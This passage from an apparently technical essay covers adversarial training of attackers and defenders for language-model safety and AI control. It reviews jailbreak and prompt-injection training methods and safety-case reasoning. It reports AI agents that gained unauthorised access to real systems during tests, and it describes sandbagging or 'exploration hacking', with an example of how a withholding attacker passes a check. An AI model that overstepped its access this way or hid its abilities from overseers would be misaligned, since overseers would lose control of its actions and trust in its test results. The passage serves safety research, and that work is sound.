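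MAGIC's defender also remained easy to break in longer conversations. An attacker that could try ten approaches to each harmful request succeeded on 85.4 percent of requests, down from 94.9 percent before training. Individual attempts succeeded 43.0 percent of the time, down from 50.7 percent. The rate per request is more useful to a developer whose attacker can keep trying.

Training reduced some models' usefulness more than others'. AdvGame left scores on a broad test of knowledge almost unchanged, at 71.8 percent for Qwen and 69.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of disguised harmless requests that Qwen answered fell from 100 to 94.4 percent, while Llama's fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent. MAGIC hardly changed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's general scores, but for the 14-billion-parameter version, the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 38.1 to 31.0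 percent.

Training the attacker accounts for only part of AdvGame's gain in robustness. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from learning better attacks, its success rate rose from 8.5 to 16.6 percent on WildJailbreak, but only from 4.7 to 5.1 percent on HarmBench. AdvGame also generates its training messages and replies with a moving average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. This averaging mattered more, since without it the success rate rose to 49.5 percent on WildJailbreak and 19.9 percent on HarmBench.

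### One model playing both sides

Self-RedTeam, which Mickel Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. La Malfa and colleagues explain how this could weaken the attacker. Let $\pi$ be the shared model, $a$ the attacker's message, $d$ the defender's reply and $r$ the defender's reward. Each game pushes the model's weights in the direction

$$r \left[ \nabla \log \pi(d \mid a) - \nabla \log \pi(a) \right] .$$

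If the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, and the model becomes more likely to give that reply as defender and less likely to send that message as attacker. If the attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, and the model becomes more likely to send the message and less likely to fall for it. Both roles share the same weights, so training one also alters the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model drifts towards agreeing with itself and stops looking for attacks that it can't handle.

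We can't tell from the argument how large the conflict is. The model receives different instructions for each role, which may help it keep the roles separate.

Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights for each role. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the largest version added about 2 percent to the number of parameters, and training took five hours on three graphics processors. The researchers compared its attackers with Self-RedTeam's on 100 harmful requests, first against the original model and then against the other method's defender:

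| Attacker and model size | Against the original model | Against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, 3 billion | 35% | 17% |
| Shared weights, 3 billion | 18% | 6% |
| Separate weights, 7 billion | 24% | 18% |
| Shared weights, 7 billion | 9% | 6% |

Against the same target, the attackers with separate weights did about twice as well or better, which supports the argument. The last column is weaker evidence about the defenders, because each defender faced a different attacker. At 7 billion parameters, the shared-weight defender cut its opponent's success rate by a quarter compared with the original model, from 24 to 18 percent. The separate-weight defender cut its opponent's by a third, from 9 to 6 percent. With only 100 requests per pairing, chance could easily explain the difference between these two reductions.

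The stronger attackers did not reliably produce defenders that did better on fixed sets of attacks. At 3 billion parameters, HarmBench attacks succeeded 8.8 percent of the time against the defender with separate weights and 15.6 percent against the one with shared weights. At 7 billion, both figures were 15.6 percent. At 14 billion, the defender with separate weights did worse, with attacks succeeding 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for the one with shared weights. The two methods also train different numbers of weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles.

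The new method's clearest advantage was in preserving usefulness. Self-RedTeam reduced the smallest model's average score on reasoning tests from 74.5 to 67.1 percent, while the new method reduced it only to 73.8 percent. Willingness to answer harmless requests stayed within three percentage points of the original model's at every size.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger effort in *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red is an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material a model reads while working, such as an email or web page. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent OpenAI production model.

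GPT-Red is allowed to change only a specified part of the material, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. The defenders train at the same time and get reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so a defender gains little by refusing to work.

In scenarios that differed from its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the conversation itself, now succeed against GPT-5.6 only 0.05 percent of the time. OpenAI reports that it tested for over-refusal and that the model's ordinary capabilities did not suffer.

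The attacker that succeeded 0.05 percent of the time had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. The Go defenders also beat the attackers they had trained against, but then lost to the next attacker. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

OpenAI kept some of its strongest attacks, and whole categories of task, out of GPT-5.6's training. *GPT-Red* reports that the model resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks in tests using these held-out attacks and tasks. The tests are harder than ordinary use because they include attacks chosen for their past success. Grading errors also keep some scores below 100 percent. On a public set of attacks by human red-teamers, the only attack recorded as successful had been graded incorrectly.

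Smaller experiments support training the attacker along with the defender. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those that faced a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could practise on the defender before each attack. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, with little sign of forgetting. In another run, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that it was looking for weaknesses particular to each defender.

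### Two current models or a population?

AdvGame, MAGIC and Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play each train one current attacker against one current defender. Wen and colleagues tested saved versions of their attackers and defenders against each other, but did not use the results to choose opponents for training. GPT-Red faces many defenders, including past OpenAI models, but its training procedure does not solve a meta-game to set how often GPT-Red faces each one.

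Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, do keep populations on both sides and solve a meta-game. (Hennes and colleagues also solve one, but there the language model writes programs that play on its behalf.)

| Study | Who is trained | What is rewarded | Old opponents | Equilibrium claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Separate attacker and defender, together | Winning pairwise comparisons | Only blended into a moving average | Unique Nash equilibrium of an idealised game |
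| Wen and colleagues | Separate attacker and defender, in turn | A classifier's verdict on harm and refusal | Not used in training | Subgame-perfect equilibrium, approximated |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Two sets of extra weights on one frozen model | A classifier's verdict on harm and refusal | Not used in training | Nash equilibrium, which may be useless |
| *GPT-Red* | One attacker and many defenders | Valid attacks, or resisting and finishing the task | Past defenders | None |
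| Ma and colleagues | Populations of attackers and defenders | A toxicity score, plus variety in attacks | Both sides, weighted by the meta-game | Approximate Nash equilibrium |

Ma and colleagues follow the PSRO loop, with reinforcement learning as the oracle for both sides. The players hold conversations of three turns, and a separate model scores each reply for toxicity, with scores above zero counting as harmful. After 15 rounds, exploitability had fallen from 6.2 to about 0.8, and roughly 10 percent of attacks succeeded. (Exploitability here is the sum of both players' possible gains, in units of the toxicity score.)

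Their best evidence for keeping a population comes from players trained against a single fixed opponent. One such defender had an average toxicity score of −9.65 against the attacker it trained with, well on the safe side, but +7.43 against an attacker from the population. An attacker trained against a single defender also did worse against one from the population, with its score falling from +10.02 to −6.90. As with the poker programs, strong results against a familiar opponent did not carry over to new ones.

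The fall in exploitability is less conclusive because it was estimated with approximate best responses, so the figure of 0.8 may be too low. The convergence proof requires nearly optimal responses and a bonus for variety that fades to zero. The same kind of toxicity model supplied both the rewards and the measurements, so a weakness in it could affect both.

The defender's reward did not encourage helpfulness, and Ma and colleagues found that safety training made the defender worse at following instructions. The decline was smaller when training conversations had three to five turns rather than one or two. The players were 3-billion-parameter models from 2023, and none of the four later studies in the table repeats the experiment with stronger models.

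## Why does the process fail to converge?

In the experiments on the robot's map and the Mumbai road network, double oracle stopped because neither side had a better strategy left. The Go researchers stopped after nine rounds, while their newest attacker was still beating the final defender. Population training on a real control protocol would probably end more like the Go experiment, and the developer would have to work out from the results why it had not converged.

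There are four signs of trouble to look for:

| What the tester sees | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| New attacks keep succeeding until the budget runs out | The path to equilibrium passes through very many strategies |
| Worst-case loss rises from one round to the next | The meta-game lacks an attack that does well against the new mixture |
| Old attacks work again, or strategies never settle | Training drops old strategies or keeps changing them |
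| Nothing new helps, but the defender is still weak | The oracle failed, or the training target hid the weakness |

### New attacks until the budget runs out

Double oracle with exact oracles must reach an equilibrium in a finite game, but the proof doesn't rule out adding every strategy first. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, by Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, describes a game in which this can happen.

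In the bigger-number game, two players each choose a whole number from 0 to $2^k - 1$ without seeing the other's choice. If the numbers are equal, nobody scores. Otherwise the player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the largest number, which nothing can beat.

Suppose each population starts with just the number 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. Once both players have 1, both choose it in the meta-game's equilibrium, and the best response becomes 2. Every round adds only the next number, so the loop needs $2^k - 1$ rounds to reach the largest. For $k = 20$ that is 1,048,575 rounds, or about 120 years if each round takes an hour. Starting from random numbers reduces the number of rounds, but the expected number is still proportional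 to $2^k$.

The rules of this game are short because the players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, starting from the left. After each digit, the state only has to include who is ahead, if anyone, and whether the final difference could still be exactly one. The number of states grows in proportion to $k$, while the number of strategies doubles with every extra digit. Every best response in this game is unique, so the slow convergence doesn't depend on tie-breaking, unlike in some of the paper's other games, which are slow only if the algorithm breaks ties badly.

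The tester would not be able to tell how far there was to go, because the worst-case loss stays at 2 points, the highest possible, in every round until the players reach the largest number, when it drops to 0. Ignoring small improvements would not save time, because each new number gains the full 2 points.

Zhang and Sandholm contrast this with a guess-the-string game, where one player hides a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. At the exact equilibrium, the hider uses every string equally often, so the number of rounds double oracle needs again grows exponentially with $k$. But it finds a good approximation quickly. When both players have the same $t$ strings, the hider chooses each with probability $1/t$, so the best guess succeeds with that probability. Reaching $t$ strings each takes about $2t$ rounds, so after about 200 rounds a guesser can succeed only 1 percent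 of the time. For $k = 20$, the remaining rounds could lower that figure by at most one percentage point.

The number of strategies in the equilibrium is a poor predictor of how long training will take. The bigger-number game can take a million rounds to solve even roughly, although its equilibrium has only one strategy. In the guess-the-string game, a few hundred rounds are enough for most purposes, even though the equilibrium has a million strategies.

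Zhang and Sandholm say that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds in practice, even in games far too large to list. But it can also be slow in games that weren't designed to make it slow. In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang and Wellman (2023) cite earlier work in which double oracle approached equilibrium so slowly that adding random strategies sped it up substantially.

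Training against a different opponent mix can sometimes avoid a long series of iterations. Wang and Wellman give an example of a non-zero-sum game with 1,000 strategies per player. Double oracle starts at strategy 1 and adds the others in order until it reaches the equilibrium at strategy 1,000. If the opponent instead plays strategies 1 and 2 half the time each, strategy 3 earns 0.1 and strategy 1,000 earns 0.102, so an exact oracle adds strategy 1,000 next.

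Their method therefore uses a rough equilibrium of the meta-game as the target. It starts from an equal mixture of all strategies, adjusts the mixture with the replicator equation, and stops when the total that the players could gain by switching within the meta-game falls below a set threshold. In Leduc poker, every threshold they report gave a better final result than double oracle. The rough equilibrium was also less exploitable in the full game than the exact equilibrium of the same meta-game, which they think explains the improvement.

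They also tried the method on a network-security game, in which an attacker tries to compromise a series of points in a network and a defender chooses which to protect. With 100 points, each side has up to $2^{100}$ possible actions at every step, so they first reduced the game to 125 diverse strategies. Their method converged faster than double oracle or fictitious play and varied less between starting points.

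Using a threshold weakens the guarantee. With an exact oracle, the final population is certain to contain an approximate equilibrium, with an error up to the chosen threshold, but it may not contain an exact one. Wang and Wellman suggest switching to ordinary double oracle later if the user needs an exact equilibrium.

No target is best for every game. Zhang and colleagues proved that any rule based only on the payoff table is slow on some games, and that another rule can solve those same games quickly. If the equilibrium uses $S$ strategies, the other rule needs at most $S + 2$ rounds. In a game with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses one of them, it needs at most 3 rounds instead of at least 99. But the faster rule relies on payoffs from the full game, which a developer doesn't have.

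### Worst-case loss that rises between rounds

A defender can get worse before it gets better. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a game that Patrick Jordan and colleagues published in 2010. Both players have the same four strategies, and the table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
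| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the population grows in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. In each meta-game, the equilibrium is for both players to use the newest strategy. When both use strategy 1, a player that switches to strategy 4 raises its payoff from 1 to 4, so the regret is 3. When both use strategy 2, the same switch raises the payoff from 2 to 6, and when both use strategy 3, from 3 to 8. The regret therefore rises from 3 to 4 to 5, then falls to 0 when strategy 4 joins the population.

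This example is limited as a warning about double oracle because it isn't zero-sum and it imposes the order in which strategies are added. An exact oracle would add strategy 4 immediately, because 4 is the best response to 1.

*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a zero-sum game in which exact double oracle gets worse before it improves. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and strategies 1 and 3 tie. A player who starts with strategy 1 has a worst-case loss of 1. The oracle adds strategy 2, which wins the meta-game, and the worst-case loss rises to 2. The next round adds strategy 3, which no strategy beats, and the worst-case loss falls to 0. (The paper adds the two players' losses together, so it reports the first two losses as 2 and 4.) In a larger version with nine strategies, the loss rose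 in every round except the last.

The population improved even in the round when the loss went up. With strategies 1 and 2 available, a player can use strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third, which limits the loss to 2/3. The meta-game's equilibrium doesn't use this mixture because the meta-game doesn't contain strategy 3.

*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) therefore recommends judging a population by its least exploitable mixture. Every earlier mixture remains available as strategies are added, so the exploitability of the best mixture never rises. It reaches zero exactly when the population contains an equilibrium of the full game.

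A developer who can't find that mixture can at least keep the best one found so far. In the guess-the-string game, the hider's loss jumps every other round. When the hider finds a string that the guesser lacks, the meta-game's solution uses only that string, and a newly trained guesser then wins every time. One round earlier, the guesser could succeed only with probability $1/t$. A developer who always deployed the latest mixture would therefore have an even chance of stopping at a useless one.

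### Choosing the least exploitable mixture

Anytime double oracle, the exact version of Anytime PSRO, uses the least exploitable mixture both as the result of each round and as the training target. To find the defender's mixture, it solves a game in which the defender may use only protocols in the population, while the attacker may use any attack. It finds the attacker's mixture by solving the game with these restrictions reversed. If the defender's population grows from $P$ to $P'$, then

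$$\min_{x \text{ on } P'} W(x) \le \min_{x \text{ on } P} W(x),$$

because every mixture of protocols in $P$ is also a mixture of protocols in $P'$. The worst-case loss therefore cannot rise.

Most games are too large to solve this way. One alternative is to adjust the defender's mixture repeatedly against exact best responses, which took 100 best-response calculations per round in Leduc poker. Anytime PSRO needs less computation because it trains a single attacker continuously while the defender's mixture adapts to it. But that attacker only approximates the best response, so McAleer and colleagues can no longer guarantee that the loss won't rise.

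The method needs a good oracle because the least exploitable mixture depends on the best attack in the full game. If the attacker's oracle in the running example never found A3, the defender would still end up with the mixture that A3 exploits.

The oracle must also return a strategy that isn't already in the population. In the three-strategy game, the least exploitable mixture of strategies 1 and 2 has two best responses, strategies 2 and 3. If the oracle returns strategy 2, the population doesn't change and the loss stays at 2/3. The exact algorithm avoids this by choosing a best response from outside the population whenever there is one. A reinforcement learning program may not find such a response, and McAleer and colleagues suggest adding a reward for variety.

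In their experiments, Anytime PSRO mostly avoided ordinary PSRO's swings in exploitability. The difference was clearest in a game where each player chooses a point on a plane. Ordinary PSRO got worse many times, and took about five million practice games to become as hard to exploit as its random starting strategy. Anytime PSRO stayed less exploitable throughout. The researchers estimated exploitability in this game by training new opponents from scratch, so the figures are lower bounds. In Leduc poker, with a simple learned oracle, Anytime PSRO beat PSRO but ended far more exploitable than CFR would.

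Even if the loss never rises, it may fall slowly. Wang and Wellman tested the least exploitable mixture as a target. It converged slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points in Kuhn poker, but could be slower in Blotto. They explain that adding a strategy may hardly change the mixture, so the oracle keeps adding similar strategies.

Anytime double oracle would also climb one number at a time in the bigger-number game. Its worst-case loss would drop from 2 to 4/3 after one round, but could not go below 1 until the population contained the largest number.

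### Strategies that keep changing

Training only against the latest opponent can repeat a cycle forever, as it does with D1, A2, D2 and A3. Exact double oracle can't cycle this way, because it keeps every strategy and must either add a new one each round or stop. It loses this protection if the strategies in the population can still change.

Deep cognitive hierarchies is the parallel version of PSRO in which Lanctot and colleagues trained each level of a hierarchy against the levels below. McAleer, Fox and colleagues expected it to match double oracle on small random games if every strategy moved directly to its exact best response. It almost never converged, because the program calculated each target mixture with a slightly random procedure. A strategy's best response could therefore change even when the levels below it had not, and each change altered the targets of the levels above.

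Such changes are likely near an equilibrium, because the strategies a player uses at equilibrium all do equally well. In the running example, the defender's equilibrium probability for D1 is 5/7, or about 0.714. A small error in estimating this probability can change the best attack, which is A3 at 0.71 and A2 at 0.72.

McAleer, Fox and colleagues found that the parallel method converged if each strategy took progressively smaller steps. But convergence could be slow, and they warn that the right schedule for shrinking the steps is hard to find when neural networks are learning the strategies. Another weakness is that the user must choose the number of levels in advance, and the method can't reach an equilibrium that needs more strategies than that. Their own parallel version avoids both problems because it freezes finished strategies and adds new levels as it runs.

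A tester can distinguish a cycle from continued improvement by replaying old attacks against new defenders. In the bigger-number game, a new defender beats all the attackers from earlier rounds, but in a cycle it loses to some of them. The program should also record which strategies changed after joining the population, because a payoff table that mixes results from old and new versions of a strategy may not describe any game.

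### Improvement that stops too early

A loop can also stop adding strategies before it reaches an equilibrium, and this is the most dangerous failure because it looks like success.

The training target can prevent convergence even when the oracle is perfect. For example, Rectified Nash never finds the fourth move in the modified rock-paper-scissors game. McAleer, Fox and colleagues report that it also rarely converged in random games, and cite a 2020 study in which it failed in Kuhn poker.

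A developer can check for a bad target fairly easily by running the oracle once more against the ordinary equilibrium of the meta-game. If that run finds no better strategy, either the population contains an equilibrium or the oracle has failed, and the developer can't tell which from the payoff table.

The usual measures of convergence depend on the same oracle, so they don't help. Bighashdel and colleagues note that calculating regret requires an exact best response, and that estimates of regret get more accurate as the oracle improves. The Go attackers that got stuck in rounds 5, 6 and 8 would have made the defenders' regret look small.

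Researchers sometimes pool the strategies from several training methods and test each final mixture against the whole pool. Wang and colleagues examined this practice in games where they could calculate the true regret, and found that mixtures with high regret in the full game could have low regret against the pool. A larger pool makes the test harder to pass, but it can't reveal an attack that none of the methods found.

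### PSRO against simpler methods

The failures above come mostly from small games with known solutions. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested PSRO on five much larger games and wrote fast programs to calculate exploitability exactly in each. One is a version of Liar's Dice. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

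Rudolph and colleagues compared PSRO with six other learning algorithms. One was based on fictitious play, one on CFR, and the other four were policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action to favour those that led to better results. Three of these four were general-purpose methods, and the fourth was designed for games. In the general-purpose methods, a single network plays against itself, with a reward for randomness and a limit on how much the strategy can change in one update. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the reward and the limit would be enough to prevent the cycles of ordinary self-play.

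For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for 7,000 runs in all. The general-purpose policy-gradient methods did best overall. PSRO was largely uncompetitive. It did poorly in three of the games, and in one version of Hex it found an equilibrium with only some settings and seeds, even though that version is unusual in that the first player can always win without randomising.

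Training the oracle for longer did not rescue PSRO. In the main tests, each new strategy trained for between 125 and 8,000 games. In an extra test, the range was 2,500 to 160,000. Exploitability here is the average of the two players' shortfalls, and 1 means that an ideal opponent would win every game. The table shows the median over 50 settings and the level that only the best tenth of settings reached:

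| Game | Best tenth, main range | Best tenth, longer training | Median, main range | Median, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hex, failed moves lose the turn | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, failed moves lose the turn | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The likely reason is that the total amount of training was fixed, so training each strategy for longer left time for fewer of them. A developer with a limited budget must also choose between better attackers and more of them.

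Methods built on best responses probably had problems besides weak oracles. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the four board games, while the best versions of CFR had reached less than 0.001.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the original PSRO, although dozens of later variants exist, and that four of their five games are fairly similar. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and early experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after that. PSRO may also have better settings outside the range they searched.

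Two details of the set-up may also have favoured the policy-gradient methods. These methods started from a reward for randomness that earlier work had found to suit such games, and their results depended strongly on it. The values of this reward that worked best on average were higher than the defaults in all seven software libraries that the researchers checked. The second detail is that PSRO's oracle used deep Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, and a policy-gradient oracle might have done better.

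The results are still a good reason not to choose PSRO by default. A developer who mainly wants a defender that is hard to exploit should also try a well-tuned policy-gradient method, since it is simpler and did better in the largest comparison with exact measurements.

### Finding an equilibrium and attacking one defender

The comparison measured how well each algorithm finds strategies that are hard to exploit. Testing a finished control protocol is a different task, because the defender is fixed and the developer only has to find its worst weakness.

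Freezing the defender leaves a single-player problem. The attacker's target doesn't move, so the process can't cycle, and the developer doesn't need a payoff table or a meta-game. In the bigger-number game with $k = 20$, double oracle may need a million rounds to find the equilibrium, but a single best-response calculation finds 501 against an opponent who always chooses 500.

Finding an equilibrium also takes more computing time than finding a best response. In the five games of Rudolph and colleagues, calculating an exact best response took at most 47 seconds on a 24-core processor. Their equilibrium solvers ran for 512 rounds and had to repeat a similar calculation in each one.

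Attacking a frozen defender can still be very hard. Zhang and Sandholm point out that even single-player planning with hidden information is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Learned attackers can fail completely, as the chess attacker did, which probably never won a game and so had no wins to learn from.

The two tasks, training a defender and testing it, can therefore fail independently. Population training may never converge and still produce an attacker that finds a serious weakness in the final defender. It may also produce an excellent defender but attackers too weak to show how good the defender is. A developer can use different methods for each task, such as a policy-gradient method to train the defender and several kinds of search to attack it. Policy-gradient self-play does not leave behind a varied collection of attackers, so the developer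 would have to train those separately or take them from a population.

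## What safety claims do the results support?

When population training finishes or the money for it runs out, the developer has a defender, a collection of attacks, and a number $L$, the largest loss that any of these attacks inflicts on the defender. These results more directly support the claim that the control protocol can lose at least $L$ than the claim the developer would like to make, that it will lose at most $L$ in use. The second claim requires several more premises, few of which come with any guarantee.

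### Refuting a claim and supporting one

As in poker, any attack that obeys the rules gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If a developer claims that a protocol loses at most 0.2, one attack with a true success rate above 0.2 refutes the claim, regardless of whether training converged, how anyone found the attack, or whether a better one exists. For example, the ninth Go attacker showed that the final defender was still vulnerable to rings, even though training had not converged.

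The developer must still rule out luck. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40 of 100 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true success rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at least

$$0.40 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 100}} \approx 0.28 ,$$

so the claim of 0.2 is almost certainly false. If this attack was the best of 20 that the developer tried, replacing $\ln 20$ with $\ln 400$ allows for the selection. The bound then falls to 0.23, which is still enough.

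The simulation also has to be faithful, but only in the parts that this attack uses. The developer can replay the attack on a more realistic copy of the system and ask an expert to confirm that the harm was real. This check would have excluded the wins that one Go attacker got by dragging games out to the move limit. A safety claim requires the simulation to be faithful much more broadly, because the claim covers every attack that anyone might try, including attacks nobody has thought of.

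A search that finds nothing supports the claim only as far as the search was strong. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a protocol has a serious weakness, and that a search would find such a weakness with probability $s$. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls from 0.5 to

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s} .$$

With $s = 0.9$ this is about 9 percent, and with $s = 0.3$ it is 41 percent. Repeating the weaker search ten times leaves the figure at 41 percent if every run has the same blind spot.

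*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly treats stress tests as evidence about how sound an assumption is. Nobody can calculate $s$ for a real control protocol. Planted weaknesses and small games with exact solutions give some idea of it, but mostly for the kinds of weakness the developer already understands.

### The argument from convergence

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A safety case that relied on population training would need these premises:

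1. The simulator matches deployment and omits none of the attacker's moves.
2. The estimated payoffs are close to the true ones.
3. The oracle is at least as strong as the real attacker and tries its hardest.
4. The loop has converged at a loss of $L$.
5. The developer deploys the mixture it tested and keeps each random draw hidden.

The conclusion is that deployment loses at most $L$.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a similar argument for a different method, debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges the result, and training rewards the systems accordingly. Their four claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of this game, that the system makes few mistakes at such an equilibrium, that the error rate stays below a limit $\varepsilon$ during deployment, and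 that errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. They do not think the sketch can yet be used to make a strong safety argument.

For a control protocol, it helps to give each possible error its own term:

$$\text{loss in deployment} \le \hat{L} + \epsilon + g + s_0 + d .$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the highest estimated loss of the chosen mixture against any attack in the population, and $\epsilon$ is the sampling error. The gap $g$ is how much more loss the real attacker's best attack would cause in the simulator than the best attack in the population would. The term $s_0$ is the largest amount by which an attack's loss in deployment exceeds its loss in the simulator, and $d$ is the extra loss if the developer deploys something other than the tested mixture. In the running example with A3 still missing, $\hat{L}$ was 0.35 and $g$ was 0.2375. More runs reduce $\epsilon$ but not the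 other terms.

#### The simulator

No simulator matches deployment exactly, and a developer can be wrong about even a simulator's basic features. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which the company's Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In four cases Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a group that included the fourth case. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test acted outside its intended environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

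A payoff table for such a test would have left out every move that used the internet.

A simulator that differs from deployment can still support a safety claim if attacks succeed at least as often in the simulator as they would in deployment. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) requires this in its outline of a safety case. A developer can work towards it by giving the simulated attacker more information and more attempts than a real attacker would have.

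That deals with the differences that the developer knows about, but not with missing moves. Suppose 5 percent of real tasks are of a kind that the simulator lacks, and the protocol never catches an attack on them. If attacks fell on tasks at random, a loss of 0.02 would rise to

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069 .$$

An attacker that recognises these tasks, though, can wait for one and succeed every time. It is no comfort that such tasks are rare.

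A developer can instead narrow the deployment to fit the simulator. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI research agent in an offline data centre. It works on a set of questions for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. This setup rules out many actions that a simulator might omit, but it also makes the system less useful. The agent could still cause harm through what it writes in the paper, so the simulator has to represent misleading research well.

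#### The estimates

More runs reduce random error, the only term that the developer can make as small as the budget allows, but they don't remove the grader's mistakes. The developer can estimate the grader's accuracy by having experts check a random sample of runs, and then correct the result. But if the sample comes from attacks that the oracle found, it will probably overstate the grader's accuracy. An attacker gets no reward for harm that the grader misses, so training steers it towards the kinds of harm that the grader recognises. The check also needs examples from other sources.

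#### The attacker

The real attacker may be better than the oracle. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* requires the red team's stand-in to be at least as competent as the AI system it represents, and suggests offsetting a lack of skill by giving the red team information about the protocol.

Extra information helps an attacker that knows how to use it, but it does little to make up for a lack of ideas for attacks. The Go attackers could query a frozen copy of their opponent without limit, and three of the nine still seem to have stopped making progress. This problem gets worse if the AI system is more capable than the people or models testing it.

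A developer can avoid this mismatch by using the system itself as the attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a red team that prompts or retrains the model to attempt a stand-in for harm. The model has the right abilities, but it may not use them. Buhl and colleagues call one version of this problem exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, to keep training from reinforcing them. They say nobody currently knows how to get robust guarantees against it.

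One suggested check is to freeze the suspected model and train its opponent further. If the suspected model's reward does not fall much, that is evidence it was not holding back. This check catches an attacker that plays carelessly, but it misses one that leaves out some of its attacks and plays the rest perfectly. Suppose the attacker in the running example knows about A3 but hides it, and plays A1 and A2 half the time each. D1 and D2 both lose 0.35 to this mixture, so further training cannot help the defender do better, and the attacker passes.

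They also suggest drawing many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate how much a longer search should achieve. If a weaker trusted model finds A3 this way, the stronger model was probably holding back or had got stuck. If the weaker model doesn't find A3, the developer learns much less, because the attack may be too hard for that model.

Evaluators have also looked for direct signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from AI models, used an AI reviewer to read the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Relying on this evidence requires trusting the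 model's written reasoning and the company's answers.

#### Convergence

The safety claim doesn't require convergence, because it depends on the final mixture's worst-case loss, which double oracle with exact oracles computes in every round as *high*. A developer who stops early gives up the chance of a better defender, but the claim about the one they have is still sound.

With a learned oracle, the developer's last step has to be training an attacker against the current mixture. If the developer instead finishes by solving the table again, $L$ is only the value of the meta-game, and no attacker has trained against the new mixture.

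If new attacks are still succeeding in a run, the developer also has reason to expect more of them. An absence of new attacks is evidence that few remain only to the extent that the oracle is good at finding them.

Buhl and colleagues expect that models will generally approach equilibrium with enough training, because training rewards good play. This is plausible for many games, but it can take a million rounds in the bigger-number game, and players that train only against the latest opponent may never reach equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues use properties of equilibrium play to show that the system is honest, so their argument requires the models to reach equilibrium. A developer who has measured the worst-case loss of one fixed defender does not need that assumption.

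#### The deployed defender

A good test result may no longer hold if the developer deploys the protocol slightly differently from how it was tested. At equilibrium in the running example, the defender plays D1 with probability 5/7 and loses 0.486. If the attacker can see each draw, the loss rises to about 0.629, which is worse than using D1 every time. If the draws stay hidden but busy staff use D1 nine times in ten, A2 causes a loss of 0.56.

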